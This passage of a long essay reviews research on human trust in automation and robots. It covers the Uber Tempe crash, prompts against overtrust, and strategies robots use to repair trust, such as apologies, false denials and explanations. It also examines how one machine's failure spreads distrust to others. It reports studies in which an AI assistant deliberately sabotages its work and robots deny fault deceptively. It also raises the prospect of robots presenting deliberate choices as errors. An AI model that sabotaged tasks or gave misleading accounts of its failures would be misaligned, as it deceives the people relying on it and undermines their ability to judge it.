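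The operator spent nearly a third of the trip looking down towards her phone, which was streaming a television programme. On an earlier pass along the same stretch of road, she had looked down for 26.5 seconds straight. Before the crash, she looked down for about five seconds, looked up one second before impact, and began to steer 0.02 seconds before it. The NTSB calculated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to react and prevent the crash.

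She had completed that test route 73 times with the car driving itself. The NTSB called her long distraction "a typical effect of automation complacency", but complacency is only part of the explanation, because she started streaming the programme before the car left the depot, against company rules. Still, someone who expected to have to grab the wheel at any moment would probably not have done so. Between April 2017 and February 2018, Uber caught 18 other operators using their phones, even though it checked the videos from its in-car cameras infrequently.

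The NTSB named the operator's distraction as the probable cause of the crash, and Uber's poor risk assessment, weak supervision and failure to deal with complacency as contributing factors. Uber had originally put two people in each car, one to watch the road and one to record events on a laptop. About five months before the crash, it gave both jobs to one person so that it could run more cars. This removed a colleague who could have helped watch the road and would have noticed the television programme. Investigators found no evidence that anyone at Uber had ever reviewed the operator's videos, and she had received a performance award at the end of 2017.

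The NTSB also cited driver inattention and overreliance on automation as causes of crashes in Williston, Florida, in 2016 and Culver City, California, in 2018. Those drivers were using driver-assistance systems in ordinary cars, so the problem extends beyond test vehicles and one company's staff.

### Displays and prompts

Designers can try to lower trust that is too high, a practice researchers call trust dampening. The simplest method is to continuously show people how reliable the machine is. *Adaptive trust calibration for human-AI collaboration* (Okamura and Yamada, 2020) compared this with a prompt that appears only when someone seems to be relying on the machine too much.

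Participants flew a simulated drone along a road to look for potholes. At each checkpoint they could let the drone inspect the road automatically or examine a photograph themselves. The automatic inspection was right 90 per cent of the time in good weather, but after the sixth checkpoint a thunderstorm reduced that to 50 per cent. Everyone could see and hear the storm, and a gauge on the screen showed the drop in reliability. Four of the five groups also received a prompt if they chose automatic inspection during the storm and had chosen it at least once at the previous two checkpoints. The table gives averages for the 116 people who got far enough to be included.

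| Prompt | Manual inspection, good weather | Manual inspection, storm | Correct answers, storm |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15% | 22% | 60% |
| Red warning sign | 11% | 37% | 62% |
| Falling tone | 20% | 42% | 65% |
| Written message | 17% | 63% | 72% |
| Drone with cartoon eyes | 20% | 37% | 62% |

The gauge alone did not significantly change what people did. The written message, "This choice might not be a good idea", nearly tripled the rate of manual inspection during the storm compared with no prompt. It was the only prompt that made a significant difference. Okamura and Yamada suggest it worked best because it mentioned the choice people had to make, while the others only signalled that something was wrong.

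The differences in correct answers were not statistically significant, but they are about the size the change in behaviour should produce. People who inspected the road themselves during the storm were right 86 per cent of the time. About 58 per cent of answers should be correct if 22 per cent of inspections are manual and the rest are automatic, and about 73 per cent if 63 per cent are manual, which is close to the observed results. The message therefore seems to have recovered nearly half of the accuracy people lost by relying on the drone instead of doing every inspection themselves.

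Some of the reliance may not have been overtrust. Automatic inspection was quicker and participants had a time limit, so they may have used it to save time, as the delegation rule allows. The message also may not have improved people's judgement. They may have deferred to the drone again, obeying its message just as they had accepted its inspections. The researchers could have tested this by clearing the weather again and watching whether people went back to automatic inspection without being told.

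Constant displays can work. Okamura and Yamada cite an earlier study by McGuirl and Sarter in which continually updated information about a system's confidence improved both trust calibration and performance. But people have to keep watching the display, and *Self-assessment in machines boosts human Trust*, a 2025 paper, notes that this can increase their workload. The paper also describes newer systems that, before showing a prompt, predict whether it will change someone's reliance.

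Both methods require the machine to detect when it is unreliable. In the drone experiment, the researchers had programmed the failure, so the prompt always came at the right time. The software in Tempe kept misclassifying the pedestrian, so a warning based on its own confidence might have come too late or not at all.

### Monitoring the operator, training and backups

A camera can detect that an operator has stopped watching the road, whether or not the software has detected a problem. After the crash, Uber installed a camera that sounds a chime and sends a report to a supervisor when the operator looks away for several seconds. Uber also put a second operator back in each car and limited operators to four hours in the driver's seat per shift. The NTSB said that the camera and the second operator begin to address the weaknesses in supervision, but gave no figures for how much they reduce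 distraction.

The timing of the crash suggests that the chime would do more to prevent bad habits than to rescue someone at the last moment. The NTSB calculated that the operator could have stopped in time by braking hard about two seconds before impact. She had looked down about six seconds before impact, so a chime three seconds into that glance would have left her roughly one second to look up, see the pedestrian and brake. A chime during the earlier 26.5-second glance, followed by a call from her supervisor, might have made her put the phone away.

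There is less evidence that training works than its popularity suggests. The *Communications of the ACM* column recommends teaching people how a robot may fail. But the Tempe operator had already had at least three weeks of training, which covered the software's limitations and included practice with dummies standing in for pedestrians. The NTSB ruled out a lack of knowledge of the system as a factor in the crash. In the evacuation experiment, people had seen the robot fail and followed it anyway. Knowing a machine's limits may correct false beliefs about what it can do, but it doesn't keep an operator watching the road for hours. After the crash, Uber began to require at least 30 hours of instruction, including material on distraction, but again there are no figures for its effect.

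A backup that works without the operator avoids this difficulty. The Volvo that Uber had modified came with automatic emergency braking, which Uber switched off during self-driving tests, partly because its radar could interfere with Uber's. Volvo simulated 20 variations of the pedestrian's movements, assuming ideal sensors and no response from the driver. Its braking avoided the collision in 17 and cut the impact speed to less than 10 miles per hour in the other three. When Uber resumed testing in December 2018, it left Volvo's braking on. Operators who know about the backup may pay even less attention, so it has to be good enough to make up for that too.

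## What repairs trust after a robot fails

People who have watched a robot fail may trust it less than it deserves. Researchers have mostly tried to restore that trust by changing what the robot says afterwards, which helps only a little. In *Repairing Trust in Robots?* (2025), Connor Esterwood and Lionel Robert pooled 22 experiments with 3,763 participants, comparing robots that tried to repair trust with robots that did not. The attempts had a statistically significant effect, but Esterwood calls it "so small that it's not practically meaningful" (Hindi, 2025, *Study finds robots struggle to repair broken human trust*). Of the strategies tested, apologies and explanations worked best.

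### What a robot can say

Suppose the firefighter's robot has reported an empty room and the next crew has found a man behind the sofa. The robot could respond in any of these ways:

| Strategy | What the robot might say | Why it might work |
|---|---|---|
| Apology | "I'm sorry I missed him." | It expresses regret, which encourages forgiveness |
| Denial | "I didn't miss him. He came in after I left." | It moves the blame elsewhere |
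| Explanation | "Soot had covered my camera, so I couldn't see behind the sofa." | It helps her judge when the robot will fail again |
| Promise | "From now on I'll check behind the furniture." | It changes what she expects next time |
| Compensation | "I'll search the next two rooms so that you can rest." | It makes up for some of the loss |

A denial can be true, in which case it is also the correct explanation. *Rethinking Trust Repair in Human-Robot Interaction* (2023) nevertheless assumes that denials work by misinforming people, because they rely largely on inaccurate information. Nagy (2023), in *Trust in human-robot collaboration*, traces compensation to the idea of restoring fairness, and notes that it can also show that whoever caused the harm understands how much damage they did.

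The strategies also differ in how much attention they need. Kox distinguishes repairs that give information, such as explanations, from those that appeal to emotion, such as apologies. A firefighter in a burning building may be too busy to follow an explanation. An apology takes less thought and may work faster, but its effect may wear off sooner.

### Why the experiments disagree

Experiments have produced conflicting results for almost every strategy for repairing trust. In *Having The Right Attitude*, Esterwood and Robert (2022) counted three studies in which apologies repaired trust and three in which they did not. Nagy's thesis lists three studies in which explanations worked and eight in which they did not, with one study on both lists.

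A small effect would produce much of this disagreement by itself. Psychologists usually call a difference of about 0.2 standard deviations small. If an apology raised trust by that much, an experiment comparing 40 people who heard it with 40 who didn't would detect the difference only about one time in seven. The rest of the time, the researchers would probably conclude that apologies don't work. Pooling the results is therefore more informative than counting successes, and explanations can be among the best strategies in the meta-analysis even though most of the studies on Nagy's list found no benefit from them.

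Differences in how well trust repair strategies work may not be entirely due to chance. The University of Michigan's *Robots who goof. Can we trust them again?* (2021) describes a study in which the effect of each strategy often depended on how the robot looked. The number of failures and the reason for them also seem to affect how well a strategy works.

### Three failures in a row

In Esterwood and Robert's *Three Strikes and you are out!* (2023), 240 people worked with a warehouse robot that made three mistakes. After each one, the robot apologised, denied responsibility, gave an explanation or made a promise, depending on the group. None of the four strategies fully restored people's ratings of the robot's trustworthiness, ability or integrity. Apologies, explanations and promises did restore ratings of its benevolence. These three worked about equally well, and denials did worst throughout.

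One would expect this if people were paying attention to the robot's mistakes. Apologising for a third mistake may make a robot seem well-meaning, but it is no evidence that the robot won't make a fourth.

In the University of Michigan's *Robot* (2023), a news release about the experiment, Robert suggests that there may be a limit to how many failures trust can survive. The experiment doesn't show that the limit is three, since it didn't test any other number of failures. Webb, Huang and colleagues (2025) point out in *When Robots Say No* that trust may also have had too little time to recover between mistakes.

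Promises are especially risky for a robot that may fail again. Tabatabaei and colleagues describe two experiments on promises. In one, by Karli and others, a promise raised trust more than an explanation did. In the other, by Nesset and others, a robot that made a promise and then failed lost more trust than a robot that had said nothing. These results are compatible because a promise raises expectations that the robot then has to meet. A robot that succeeds three times in four has about a two-in-three chance of breaking a promise not to fail in its next four tasks.

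### Errors and choices

A robot may also let someone down on purpose because it put another goal first. In *Trust Violations due to Error or Choice*, Kox, Hennekens and colleagues (2025) studied this in a simulated military mission where a partner, either a virtual human or a robot, led the way and warned of danger. After the pair ran into a hazard, the partner explained either that it had failed to detect the threat or that it had put the mission first and chosen the fastest route despite the risk.

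For both human and robot partners, explaining an error repaired ratings of ability, benevolence and integrity, while explaining a choice repaired only ratings of ability. A soldier who hears that the robot took the risk knowingly learns that it may lead him into danger again whenever the mission is urgent. He has good reason to trust it less with his safety, even if he now thinks it is good at detecting threats.

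Webb and colleagues found that people can accept a robot's choice if the robot explains it. They had 38 people play a firefighting game with a robot teammate. Halfway through, the robot refused for 30 seconds to help with a fire because it was helping a bystander leave the building, out of the player's sight. It told half the players only "I'm busy" and the others that it had to help someone evacuate first. Players rated their trust from 1 to 10 throughout the game.

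| What the robot said | Before the refusal | Just after | End of game | Share of loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "I'm busy" | 8.11 | 4.26 | 6.21 | 51% |
| It had to help someone evacuate | 7.95 | 4.74 | 7.89 | 98% |

Explaining the refusal made little difference to the initial drop in trust, but players who heard the explanation regained nearly all their trust by the end. Webb and colleagues suggest that people react emotionally to a refusal first and consider the reason later.

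A longer questionnaire, which players completed before and after the game, showed less benefit from the explanation. Trust fell by 6.4 points out of 100 without the explanation and by 5.8 points with it. These falls are nearly the same size, but Webb and colleagues treat them as evidence that the explanation helped because only the fall without it was statistically significant. The explanation may also have helped partly because it was more polite than the curt reply "I'm busy".

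The explanations probably had different effects in the two experiments because they gave different reasons. Most people would agree that a robot should get a bystander out of a burning building before helping with a fire, but fewer would agree that it should risk a soldier's safety to save time. If this is right, explaining a choice restores trust only when the person thinks the choice was good.

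### Incompetent robots and selfish ones

*A Robot Should Compensate for Its Mistakes* (Nagy, Khavas and colleagues, 2025) compared a robot's poor performance with selfishness. Nagy's thesis describes the experiment, an online game of seven rounds. In each round, a person searched a maze for coins while a robot called Pepper searched elsewhere. Each then chose whether to put their coins towards a team score or keep them, without knowing the other's choice. Pepper cooperated for three rounds. In the last four, it either found no coins or kept the coins it found. It then apologised, denied letting the team down, explained itself, offered compensation or stayed silent. The analysis covered 217 people.

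Selfishness did more damage to moral trust and to people's willingness to work with Pepper again. Nagy's explanation draws on research into how people judge each other. People accept that a competent person sometimes performs badly, so they infer little about ability from one failure. They don't expect an honest person to cheat even once, so they take a single dishonest act as proof of bad character.

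Offering compensation was the most effective strategy. It increased trust and willingness to collaborate, and people felt less uncomfortable with the robot. But in the version where Pepper found no coins, it would offer to find extra ones next time or to share some of its points, and then find nothing again. The strategy's success is surprising, given the evidence that broken promises backfire. Actually making up for a failure might work better still, but the game doesn't show how people respond to that.

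The test was not entirely fair to the other strategies. One of Pepper's explanations for keeping its coins was that it had found a lot and wanted them for itself, which is closer to a confession than an attempt to repair trust. Its denials contradicted the scores on the screen. The researchers also excluded people who misreported what Pepper had done in the final rounds, which would include anyone who believed a denial. They excluded 7 of the 21 people who heard denials after selfish behaviour, compared with about an eighth of everyone else.

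Other evidence on denials is mixed. In *Would You Trust Me Now?*, Mélot-Chesnel and De Graaf (2025) found in a laboratory experiment that denials made people more uncomfortable than apologies or compensation did, whether the robot had been incompetent or dishonest. People disposed to trust responded better to apologies than others did. *WSM-Aware HRI* (2026) reviews experiments in which apologies that accepted blame did better than denials, and denials sometimes did worse than silence. But in *The Effect of Voice and Repair Strategy on Trust Formation and Repair* (2025), denying a mistake repaired trust, as did justifying it or promising to do better.

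### Keeping trust and regaining it

Denials may work better when people can't check them. In the hospital delivery experiment by Mangalindan and colleagues, a system administrator reported each failed delivery, so people didn't see for themselves what had gone wrong. The robot then gave one of four responses: a short explanation, such as a mix-up over room numbers; a longer explanation that included a remedy; an apology with a promise not to fail again; or a denial that blamed wrong information or an absent recipient.

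The researchers estimated how each response affected trust using their hidden Markov model, which has two states, high and low trust. The states are "hidden" because nobody can observe them directly. A computer starts with guesses for how likely each event is to change a person's state, and how likely a person in each state is to let the robot deliver alone. It then uses people's choices to estimate when their trust was high, adjusts the guesses to fit the choices better, and repeats these steps until the fit stops improving. The resulting estimates of trust rose and fell with people's own ratings.

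| What happened | High trust became low | Low trust became high |
|---|---|---|
| Failure, then denial | 12% | 0% |
| Failure, then short explanation | 17% | 0% |
| Failure, then long explanation | 26% | 10% |
| Failure, then apology and promise | 33% | 4% |
| Success | 0% | 21% |

Denial was the best way to prevent a loss of trust, but it never restored trust that was already low. People who think well of the robot may readily believe that someone else caused the mistake, for example by giving it the wrong room number, and so have no reason to trust it less. But blaming someone else gives people who already think the robot unreliable no reason to expect better. The long explanations did give them a reason, such as that a staff member had cleaned a smudged camera, and this fix may have mattered more than the length of the explanation.

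The differences between messages are uncertain. The 16 participants made 960 choices, and the robot failed about a quarter of the time when it went alone. Each message therefore followed about 60 failures at most, which the researchers divided between high and low trust. They also had no group in which the robot said nothing, so some of the messages may have been no better than silence. Promises were at a further disadvantage because each delivery involved a robot with a different name, so a person who had just heard one robot promise to improve was then deciding whether to trust another.

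### Apologising with a sad face

A robot can also apologise with its face and voice. In *Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics*, 30 people worked with a four-legged robot that fetched foam bricks for a wall and counted the bricks left in storage. When it failed, it showed a sad face, apologised aloud and asked for a second chance. After the apology, people regained 44 per cent of the trust they had lost when the task was fetching and 38 per cent when it was counting.

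Most of the recovery in trust came from questions about how the robot communicated and interacted. Ratings of its competence recovered only partly, and ratings of its autonomy changed least. This resembles the warehouse experiment, where an apology restored people's sense that the robot meant well but not their view of its ability. Everyone who saw the robot fail also saw it apologise, so some of the trust might have returned without the apology. The recovery lasted longest among people in their mid-20s, but with 30 participants in total, the age groups were small.

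### When to speak

The evidence on timing also conflicts. Webb and colleagues cite an experiment by Robinette, Howard and Wagner in which a robot guided people out of a simulated building. More people followed the robot if it tried to repair trust during the emergency, when they had to decide whether to follow it, than if it tried straight after its mistake. Nagy, however, cites work by De Graaf and Liefooghe that favours apologising soon after a failure.

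Both may be right, because an apology could improve an immediate rating but wear off before someone has to make a decision. A robot that failed an hour ago may therefore need to mention the failure again when it next asks someone to depend on it. The effect of an explanation may last longer. In the firefighting game, the robot explained itself only once, when it refused, and the benefit appeared over the rest of the mission.

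A robot can also protect trust before it fails. Kox includes preventive measures, such as disclosing how uncertain a recommendation is, among the ways to repair trust. If the search robot reports that the room looks empty but that it couldn't see behind the sofa, the firefighter can look there herself, which protects both the man behind the sofa and her trust in the robot.

### Words and later performance

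People also regain trust by watching the robot do its job. In the firefighting game, players who heard only "I'm busy" recovered about half their lost trust as the robot went back to helping them. In the delivery experiment, a single success was twice as likely as the best message to turn low trust into high trust.

Fixing the mistake also helps. Tabatabaei and colleagues describe an experiment by Lane and others in which robots that corrected their own errors without asking restored more trust than robots that waited for permission or did nothing. In an online study by Lee and others, people trusted a robot more if it attempted a repair, even an imperfect one, than if it did nothing. Alzahrani and others found that trust in a small humanoid robot rose over several sessions even though its error rate stayed the same.

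The delivery model allows a rough comparison between better words and better performance. If simple and complex deliveries are equally common, its probabilities imply the following in the long run:

| Robot's success rate | Response to failure | Share of time with high trust |
|---|---|---|
| 75% | Apology and promise | 41% |
| 75% | Long explanation | 47% |
| 75% | Short explanation | 49% |
| 75% | Denial | 53% |
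| 90% | Apology and promise | 57% |

By this estimate, people would trust a more reliable robot that gives the worst message more often than a less reliable robot that gives the best one. The comparison assumes that each event would affect trust in the same way at both success rates, and it uses data from the same 16 people. Even so, it suggests that a designer who has to choose between improving reliability and improving messages should work on reliability first.

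Words are still useful when people have stopped using the robot, because it can no longer show that it has improved. Esterwood raises this concern in the University of Michigan's news release. An explanation might persuade the firefighter to try the robot again, preferably in a room she has already searched.

### When the robot is still unreliable

Researchers often judge a repair by whether trust returns to its earlier level. This is a poor target if the robot has not improved, because the failure is evidence of its ability. Kox notes that losing trust is sometimes the right response, and that repair is needed when people lose trust in a trustworthy machine.

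Repairing trust can do harm, as the delivery experiment shows. Steering the robot by hand was the better choice, so when a message restored people's trust and they acted on it, they earned fewer points on average. Some messages were also misleading, because the robots said that particular faults would not happen again even though the researchers had fixed the overall chance of success at 75 per cent throughout.

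Mangalindan and colleagues advise against denials that hide a robot's fault, but see no ethical problem with true denials. The same standard should apply to explanations and promises. A robot's statement that someone has cleaned its camera is a good reason to trust it again, provided the statement is true.

Because explaining an error restores more trust than explaining a choice, companies may be tempted to ignore this standard and program their robots to describe choices as errors. The soldier in the simulated mission might then keep following a robot he would have refused to follow if he had known its priorities.

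Apologies are harder to judge, because they are not exactly true or false. An apology suggests regret, and Kox warns that human-like cues can lead people to trust a machine for qualities it doesn't have. People may understand a robot's apology as a courtesy, like a recorded announcement that a train is late, but it still misleads them if it makes them think the robot is less likely to fail again.

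A robot doesn't have to be perfect before anyone tries to restore trust in it. The Beta model implies that people who weigh failures more heavily than successes may undertrust even a reliable robot, so reminding them of its successes would make their trust more accurate. Esterwood is stricter, arguing that a robot should confirm that it has mastered a new task before it tries to repair trust.

Webb and colleagues suggest trust satisficing for repair too, which means restoring only enough trust to keep working together. A specific explanation can help. If the search robot says it can't see behind furniture in thick smoke, the firefighter can check smoky living rooms herself and still send it down an empty corridor.

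## How one machine's failure lowers trust in others

If the firefighter hears that another maker's search robot has missed a casualty, she may trust her own robot less. This can be reasonable, because whatever made the other robot fail may also be present in hers.

The Beta model can show how far her trust should fall. Suppose, using made-up numbers and giving failures and successes equal weight, that she starts with α=9 and β=1 for any search robot, so she expects it to succeed 90 per cent of the time. One failure lowers her expectation for the robot that failed to 9/11, or about 82 per cent. Let s be the chance, in her view, that her own robot has the same strengths and weaknesses. If it does, her expectation for it should fall by the same 8 points, and if it doesn't, her expectation should stay where it was. On average, it should therefore fall by

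s × 8 percentage points.

If she thinks there is an even chance that the robots are alike, she should expect hers to succeed about 86 per cent of the time. Spillover is a mistake when people overestimate how alike the machines are.

### From one algorithm to another

In *Algorithmic Transference* (2023), Longoni, Cian and Kyung tested whether people generalise more from an algorithm's failure than from a person's. Their 13 experiments, with 3,724 participants, concerned government work such as calculating benefits and detecting fraud.

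In the first three experiments, people read an article based on a real news story. One article described a woman with cerebral palsy in Arkansas whose home care was cut from 56 hours a week to 32 without explanation. Some participants read that an algorithm had made the decision, and others read that a person had. They then rated how likely an algorithm or a person doing the same job in Kentucky was to make wrong calculations, on a scale from 1 (unlikely) to 7 (likely). The other two experiments followed the same pattern.

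| Subject of the article | Participants | Another algorithm will fail | Another person will fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disability benefits | Online volunteers | 5.32 | 4.84 |
| Social security payments | Representative US sample | 4.81 | 4.30 |
| Accusations of fraud | People trained or working in technology | 5.30 | 4.78 |

Each gap is about 0.35 standard deviations. If we picked one reader of each version at random, the one who read about an algorithm would give the higher rating about 60 per cent of the time. The technology workers generalised about as much as everyone else.

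All the participants read about a failure, so the ratings show what they expected afterwards but not how much the news changed their minds. They may already have thought that algorithms were worse at this work. In later experiments, Longoni and colleagues told everyone that 35 to 40 per cent of benefit calculations are wrong, and the gap remained. But that figure covered all calculations, so participants could still have believed that algorithms made more than their share of the errors.

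There is better evidence that perceived similarity matters. In an experiment with 502 people, participants thought algorithms doing this kind of work were more alike (5.60 out of 7) than people doing it (4.46). This difference statistically accounted for about 70 per cent of the gap in expected failures. However, participants rated similarity after predicting the failure, so some may have chosen ratings to justify their predictions.

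To make the algorithms seem less similar, the researchers told some of another 403 people that each state used different contractors, whose algorithms had very little in common. Without this information, people rated the likelihood of another algorithm failing at 5.28 and of another person failing at 4.39. With it, the ratings were 4.64 and 4.45, which did not differ significantly. If a general dislike of algorithms had caused the gap, it would have remained. However, the message explicitly said that the algorithms would be hard to group together, so a company that wants to distance itself from a rival's failure may find it harder to convince people.

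Adding a person also removed the gap. Participants who had read about a failed algorithm rated the chance of failure at 5.39 for another algorithm and 4.30 for one that only assisted a person who made the final decision. Those who had read about a human failure gave 4.60 for another person. Longoni and colleagues suggest that people stop seeing an algorithm as part of an alien group when a person oversees it. A simpler explanation is that they expect the overseer to catch mistakes. The operator in Tempe did not, so human oversight may reassure people more than it should.

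People who had read about an algorithm's failure also said they would be less willing to apply for benefits, or to complain to a consumer protection agency, if another algorithm would handle their case. This spillover was stronger among people who felt uneasy about new technology. Among those who scored below about 3.2 out of 5 for unease, it made no significant difference whether an algorithm or a person had failed.

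### From one AI to all AIs

A machine that seems to act badly on purpose can also damage the reputation of other machines. In *The AI Double Standard* (2025), Manoli, Pauketat and Anthis had people read about an office assistant that deliberately installed malicious software to have an excuse for falling behind. In a neutral version, the assistant installed ordinary software and did its work. Participants then rated, from 1 to 7, how likely the assistant was to do various immoral things, and how likely others of its kind were.

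In the first experiment, 720 people read about an unnamed chatbot or human assistant and rated assistants of the same kind. In the second, 684 people read about an AI or human assistant called Ezal and rated all AIs and all humans. The table shows the difference between the sabotage and neutral versions. The last column is the rise for the group divided by the rise for the individual, which is a rough estimate of s.

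| Who did it, and who else people judged | Rise for the individual | Rise for the group | Share that spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot; chatbot assistants | 1.90 | 1.19 | 63% |
| Human assistant; human assistants | 2.63 | 0.82 | 31% |
| Ezal the AI; all AIs | 2.79 | 1.10 | 39% |
| Ezal the human; all humans | 2.88 | 0.10 | 3% |

Sabotage by an AI named Ezal made people think worse of all AIs, but when Ezal was human, the sabotage had no significant effect on their opinion of humanity. In the first experiment, the effect on people's opinion of the whole group did not differ significantly between chatbots and human assistants. This is weak evidence that people treat the two alike, because the difference narrowly missed significance and the share of the effect that spread to the group was twice as large for chatbots.

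Manoli and colleagues suggest that AIs seem more alike than humans do, but they did not measure this. Between the experiments, they also named the assistant, widened the group and asked everyone to rate both humans and AIs. Any of these changes could have weakened spillover among humans.

Another possible explanation is that people already know much more about humans than about AIs. A story about a dishonest office worker hardly changes anyone's view of humanity, but most people have dealt with only a few AIs, so one AI's failure may change their view of AIs more. If this is the reason, spillover should weaken as people gain experience with AIs, even if they still think AIs are all alike.

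The title's "double standard" refers to how far one act changes opinion of the group, not to whether people think worse of AIs than of humans. Participants who read about sabotage by Ezal the AI still rated AIs as less likely to behave immorally (3.61) than participants who read about the human Ezal rated humans (4.15).

### What people think of the company

In most of the experiments in *When Algorithms Fail*, Srinivasan and Abi (2021) found that a company drew less criticism for an algorithm's error than for an employee's, although the results above might suggest the opposite. In one experiment, 403 people read about an investment company that relied on either algorithms or human staff. When nothing had gone wrong, their attitudes to the company were similar (5.55 for algorithms and 5.31 for people). After an error that lost customers money, the average was 4.55 if an algorithm had made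 it and 3.63 if a manager had. The error therefore seems to have lowered the average by 1.0 points when an algorithm made it and 1.7 when a manager did.

Another experiment concerned a recall of 4.8 million Fiat Chrysler vehicles because of a cruise-control fault. People thought slightly better of the company if they read that an algorithm, rather than employees, had caused the fault (4.59 versus 4.17). They also thought the algorithm was less capable of thinking and planning than employees, and less responsible for the harm. The pattern was the same when people could donate up to 150 cents of their pay through a company that had run an offensive advertisement. They gave 21 cents on average if an algorithm had designed the advertisement, and 8 cents if managers had.

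People were less forgiving when the algorithm seemed more human. The investment company lost its advantage when its algorithm was named Charles, and Twitter lost its advantage when participants read that its algorithm learned from past data. In a university admissions scenario, people judged the university more harshly for an algorithm's error than for a human's when the task was assessing applicants' personalities. Driverless cars commonly use software that learns from data, so their makers should not expect much forgiveness.

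People can be lenient towards a company whose algorithm fails and still expect other algorithms to fail, because judging responsibility is different from predicting failure. A person might think that nobody at the company meant any harm, but that software of this kind is unreliable. The failure would then do some harm to other companies that use similar software. The two sets of experiments measured these judgements separately, so they don't show how often the same person holds both.

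The findings on human oversight are harder to reconcile. After the cruise-control fault, people who had read that an algorithm caused it thought worse of Fiat Chrysler if it promised more supervision by managers (4.13) than if it promised more supervision by technology (4.71). Among people who had read that employees caused it, the pattern was reversed, though the difference was only just significant. People may want a remedy aimed at whatever went wrong. In the benefits experiment, the human overseer would make the final decision in each case, which is a more obvious safeguard than extra managers in a car factory. Srinivasan and Abi advise companies not to publicise human supervision after an algorithm's error, but one experiment with 368 people about one recall is weak evidence for that advice.

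### Blame for the same road accident

Whom people blame for a crash affects what they can infer from it. If they blame the person in the driver's seat, they have little reason to trust other automated cars less.

In *Public perception of autonomous vehicle capability determines judgment of blame and trust*, Zhang, Wallbridge and colleagues (2023) showed 206 people in Britain six traffic incidents in words and pictures. In one, the vehicle swerves to avoid a child who runs out from between parked cars. Each incident had three versions, ending in a near miss, a minor accident or an injury. Half the participants read that the driver was an advanced computer system, and the other half read that it was an experienced person. Both drivers had spotless safety records.

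People blamed the computer more than the human in five of the six incidents. The difference appeared in collisions but not in near misses. In the sixth incident, pedestrians stepped out from in front of a stopped bus, and people blamed the human more. The researchers suspected that people expect a human driver to see a bus and anticipate pedestrians, but expect a computer to be better at reacting to a sudden danger.

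They tested this on another 200 people using two versions of each of four incidents, one with some warning and one with little. For example, a pedestrian either faced the road and looked both ways before stepping out, or stepped backwards into it while facing away. People tended to blame the human more when there was some warning and the computer more when there was little. The effect was small and only just statistically significant, but it fits the bus incident.

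In the experiment with six incidents, people who already trusted automated cars in general were more likely to trust the car involved after an accident (a correlation of about 0.6). For human drivers, the corresponding correlations were between 0.1 and 0.3. People therefore seem to judge an automated car largely by what they think of automated cars in general. That would make it easier for one car's accident to lower trust in others, but the correlations do not show that an accident changes the general opinion.

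### When a person and a machine share the driving

The pattern is different when both a person and a machine could have prevented the crash. In *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes*, Awad, Levine and colleagues described cars with a main driver and a backup who could take over. Each could be a human or a machine. In every story the car killed a pedestrian, and participants rated blame and causal responsibility from 0 to 100.

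If the main driver was on a safe course and the backup wrongly swerved, people mostly blamed the backup, whether human or machine. If both drivers made a mistake, people blamed the human about 17 points more than the machine. The next table shows how the machine's average rating (for the car and its maker together) depended on who else could have acted.

| Who was driving | Rating for the machine |
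|---|---|
| Machine alone | 75.6 |
| Machine, with a human backup | 59.5 |
| Human, with a machine backup | 48.5 |

In the Tempe crash, both the automated car and its human operator failed. Awad and colleagues worry that juries will be too lenient towards faulty automation in such cases, and suggest that national regulation may be needed instead. This leniency could also limit the loss of trust in other cars, because people who blame the operator may not ask whether those cars have similar software.

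Other studies of partly automated cars disagree about whom people blame for crashes. Young's *Who's to blame when partially automated vehicles crash?* (2022) reports an online study in which drivers received most of the blame, even for crashes the researchers thought drivers could not reasonably have avoided. But the Society for Risk Analysis' *People Blame a Vehicle's Automated System More Than Its Driver* reports a study in which people were more likely to blame the automation and its manufacturer than the driver.

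Differences in wording may explain some of the disagreement. Zhang and colleagues point out that Liu and Du, who also found more blame for the automation, described its error as a malfunction and the human's as inattentiveness, so readers may have been comparing two different faults. The other results mostly make sense if people blame whoever they think should have prevented the crash. In a fully automated car, no one inside is supposed to intervene, and people expect a computer to react quickly. If the car has a human backup, they expect that person to step in. To test this, researchers would have to vary the warning signs and the sharing of control in the same experiment, while describing the errors in the same words.

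### Evidence about robots and rival companies

Of these studies, *Should AI be allowed to break the law?* (Zhang, Marcinkiewicz and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to testing spillover from cars to driverless technology. In two of its three experiments, people read nine stories in which a car crossed the centre line, for instance to pass a cyclist or avoid a pedestrian. The researchers measured acceptance of self-driving cars before and after the stories. Acceptance could rise or fall depending on how the manoeuvres turned out, so good outcomes may spill over as well as bad ones. But because people read several stories in a row, it is hard to know how a single crash would affect acceptance.

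None of these experiments put people in front of a robot, or tested whether one driverless-car company's crash lowered trust in a rival. Nearly all had participants read short scenarios and give a judgement immediately. Someone who reads about a crash a month before taking a driverless taxi may have forgotten it by then, or may have read many more articles about it.

Two experiments with robots provide tentative evidence. In the hospital delivery experiment, a failure made some people less willing to let the next robot work alone, even though it had a different name. They seem to have carried their distrust from one robot to another, but they may have ignored the names or assumed that the robots were identical. In the Bristol search, some people tried the second robot when the first did not respond, so they had not concluded that both were useless, though they only had to press a button to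 find out.

Longoni and colleagues describe research on brands in which a scandal at one company spread more to others if the company, or the attribute at fault, was typical of its category. All driverless cars have to detect pedestrians, so a failure to do so might damage rivals more than a jammed door would. In their own comparison, people rated the chance of another failure at 5.14 after an algorithm's error and 4.21 when the story was about a brand. News that "a driverless car" has hit someone might therefore harm rivals more than news that names the company, although participants in that experiment were not judging cars.

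### When generalising is reasonable

Longoni and colleagues use the word "overgeneralize" in their title because government agencies build their own algorithms or buy them from various contractors. But most participants did not know this, and as far as they knew, Arkansas and Kentucky might have bought the same program. Participants sensibly adjusted their ratings when the researchers told them that the algorithms differed.

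It can also be reasonable to generalise more from machines than from people, because machines can be copies of one another. If two cars have the same software and sensors, a scene that confuses one will probably confuse the other. For a fault in that software, s is close to 1. A human driver's mistake reveals much less about other drivers, who learned separately and have different habits.

Similar-looking machines may have different faults. After the crash in Tempe, it was right to place less trust in other test cars running Uber's software, but not in ordinary Volvos of the same model, because their own emergency braking was switched on. Two cars that look nothing alike could share a fault if their makers use the same supplier.

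How much a failure reveals about other machines also depends on its cause. A cracked camera on one car is weak evidence about the rest of the fleet, unless the cameras all come from a bad batch. Rival companies' cars may have trouble with the same situations, such as a person pushing a bicycle across a dark road, even if their software is separate, so some spillover between companies is justified. Until investigators have found the cause, nobody can estimate s well. Once a company has installed a fix for a software fault in every car, the old failure becomes weaker evidence about all of them.

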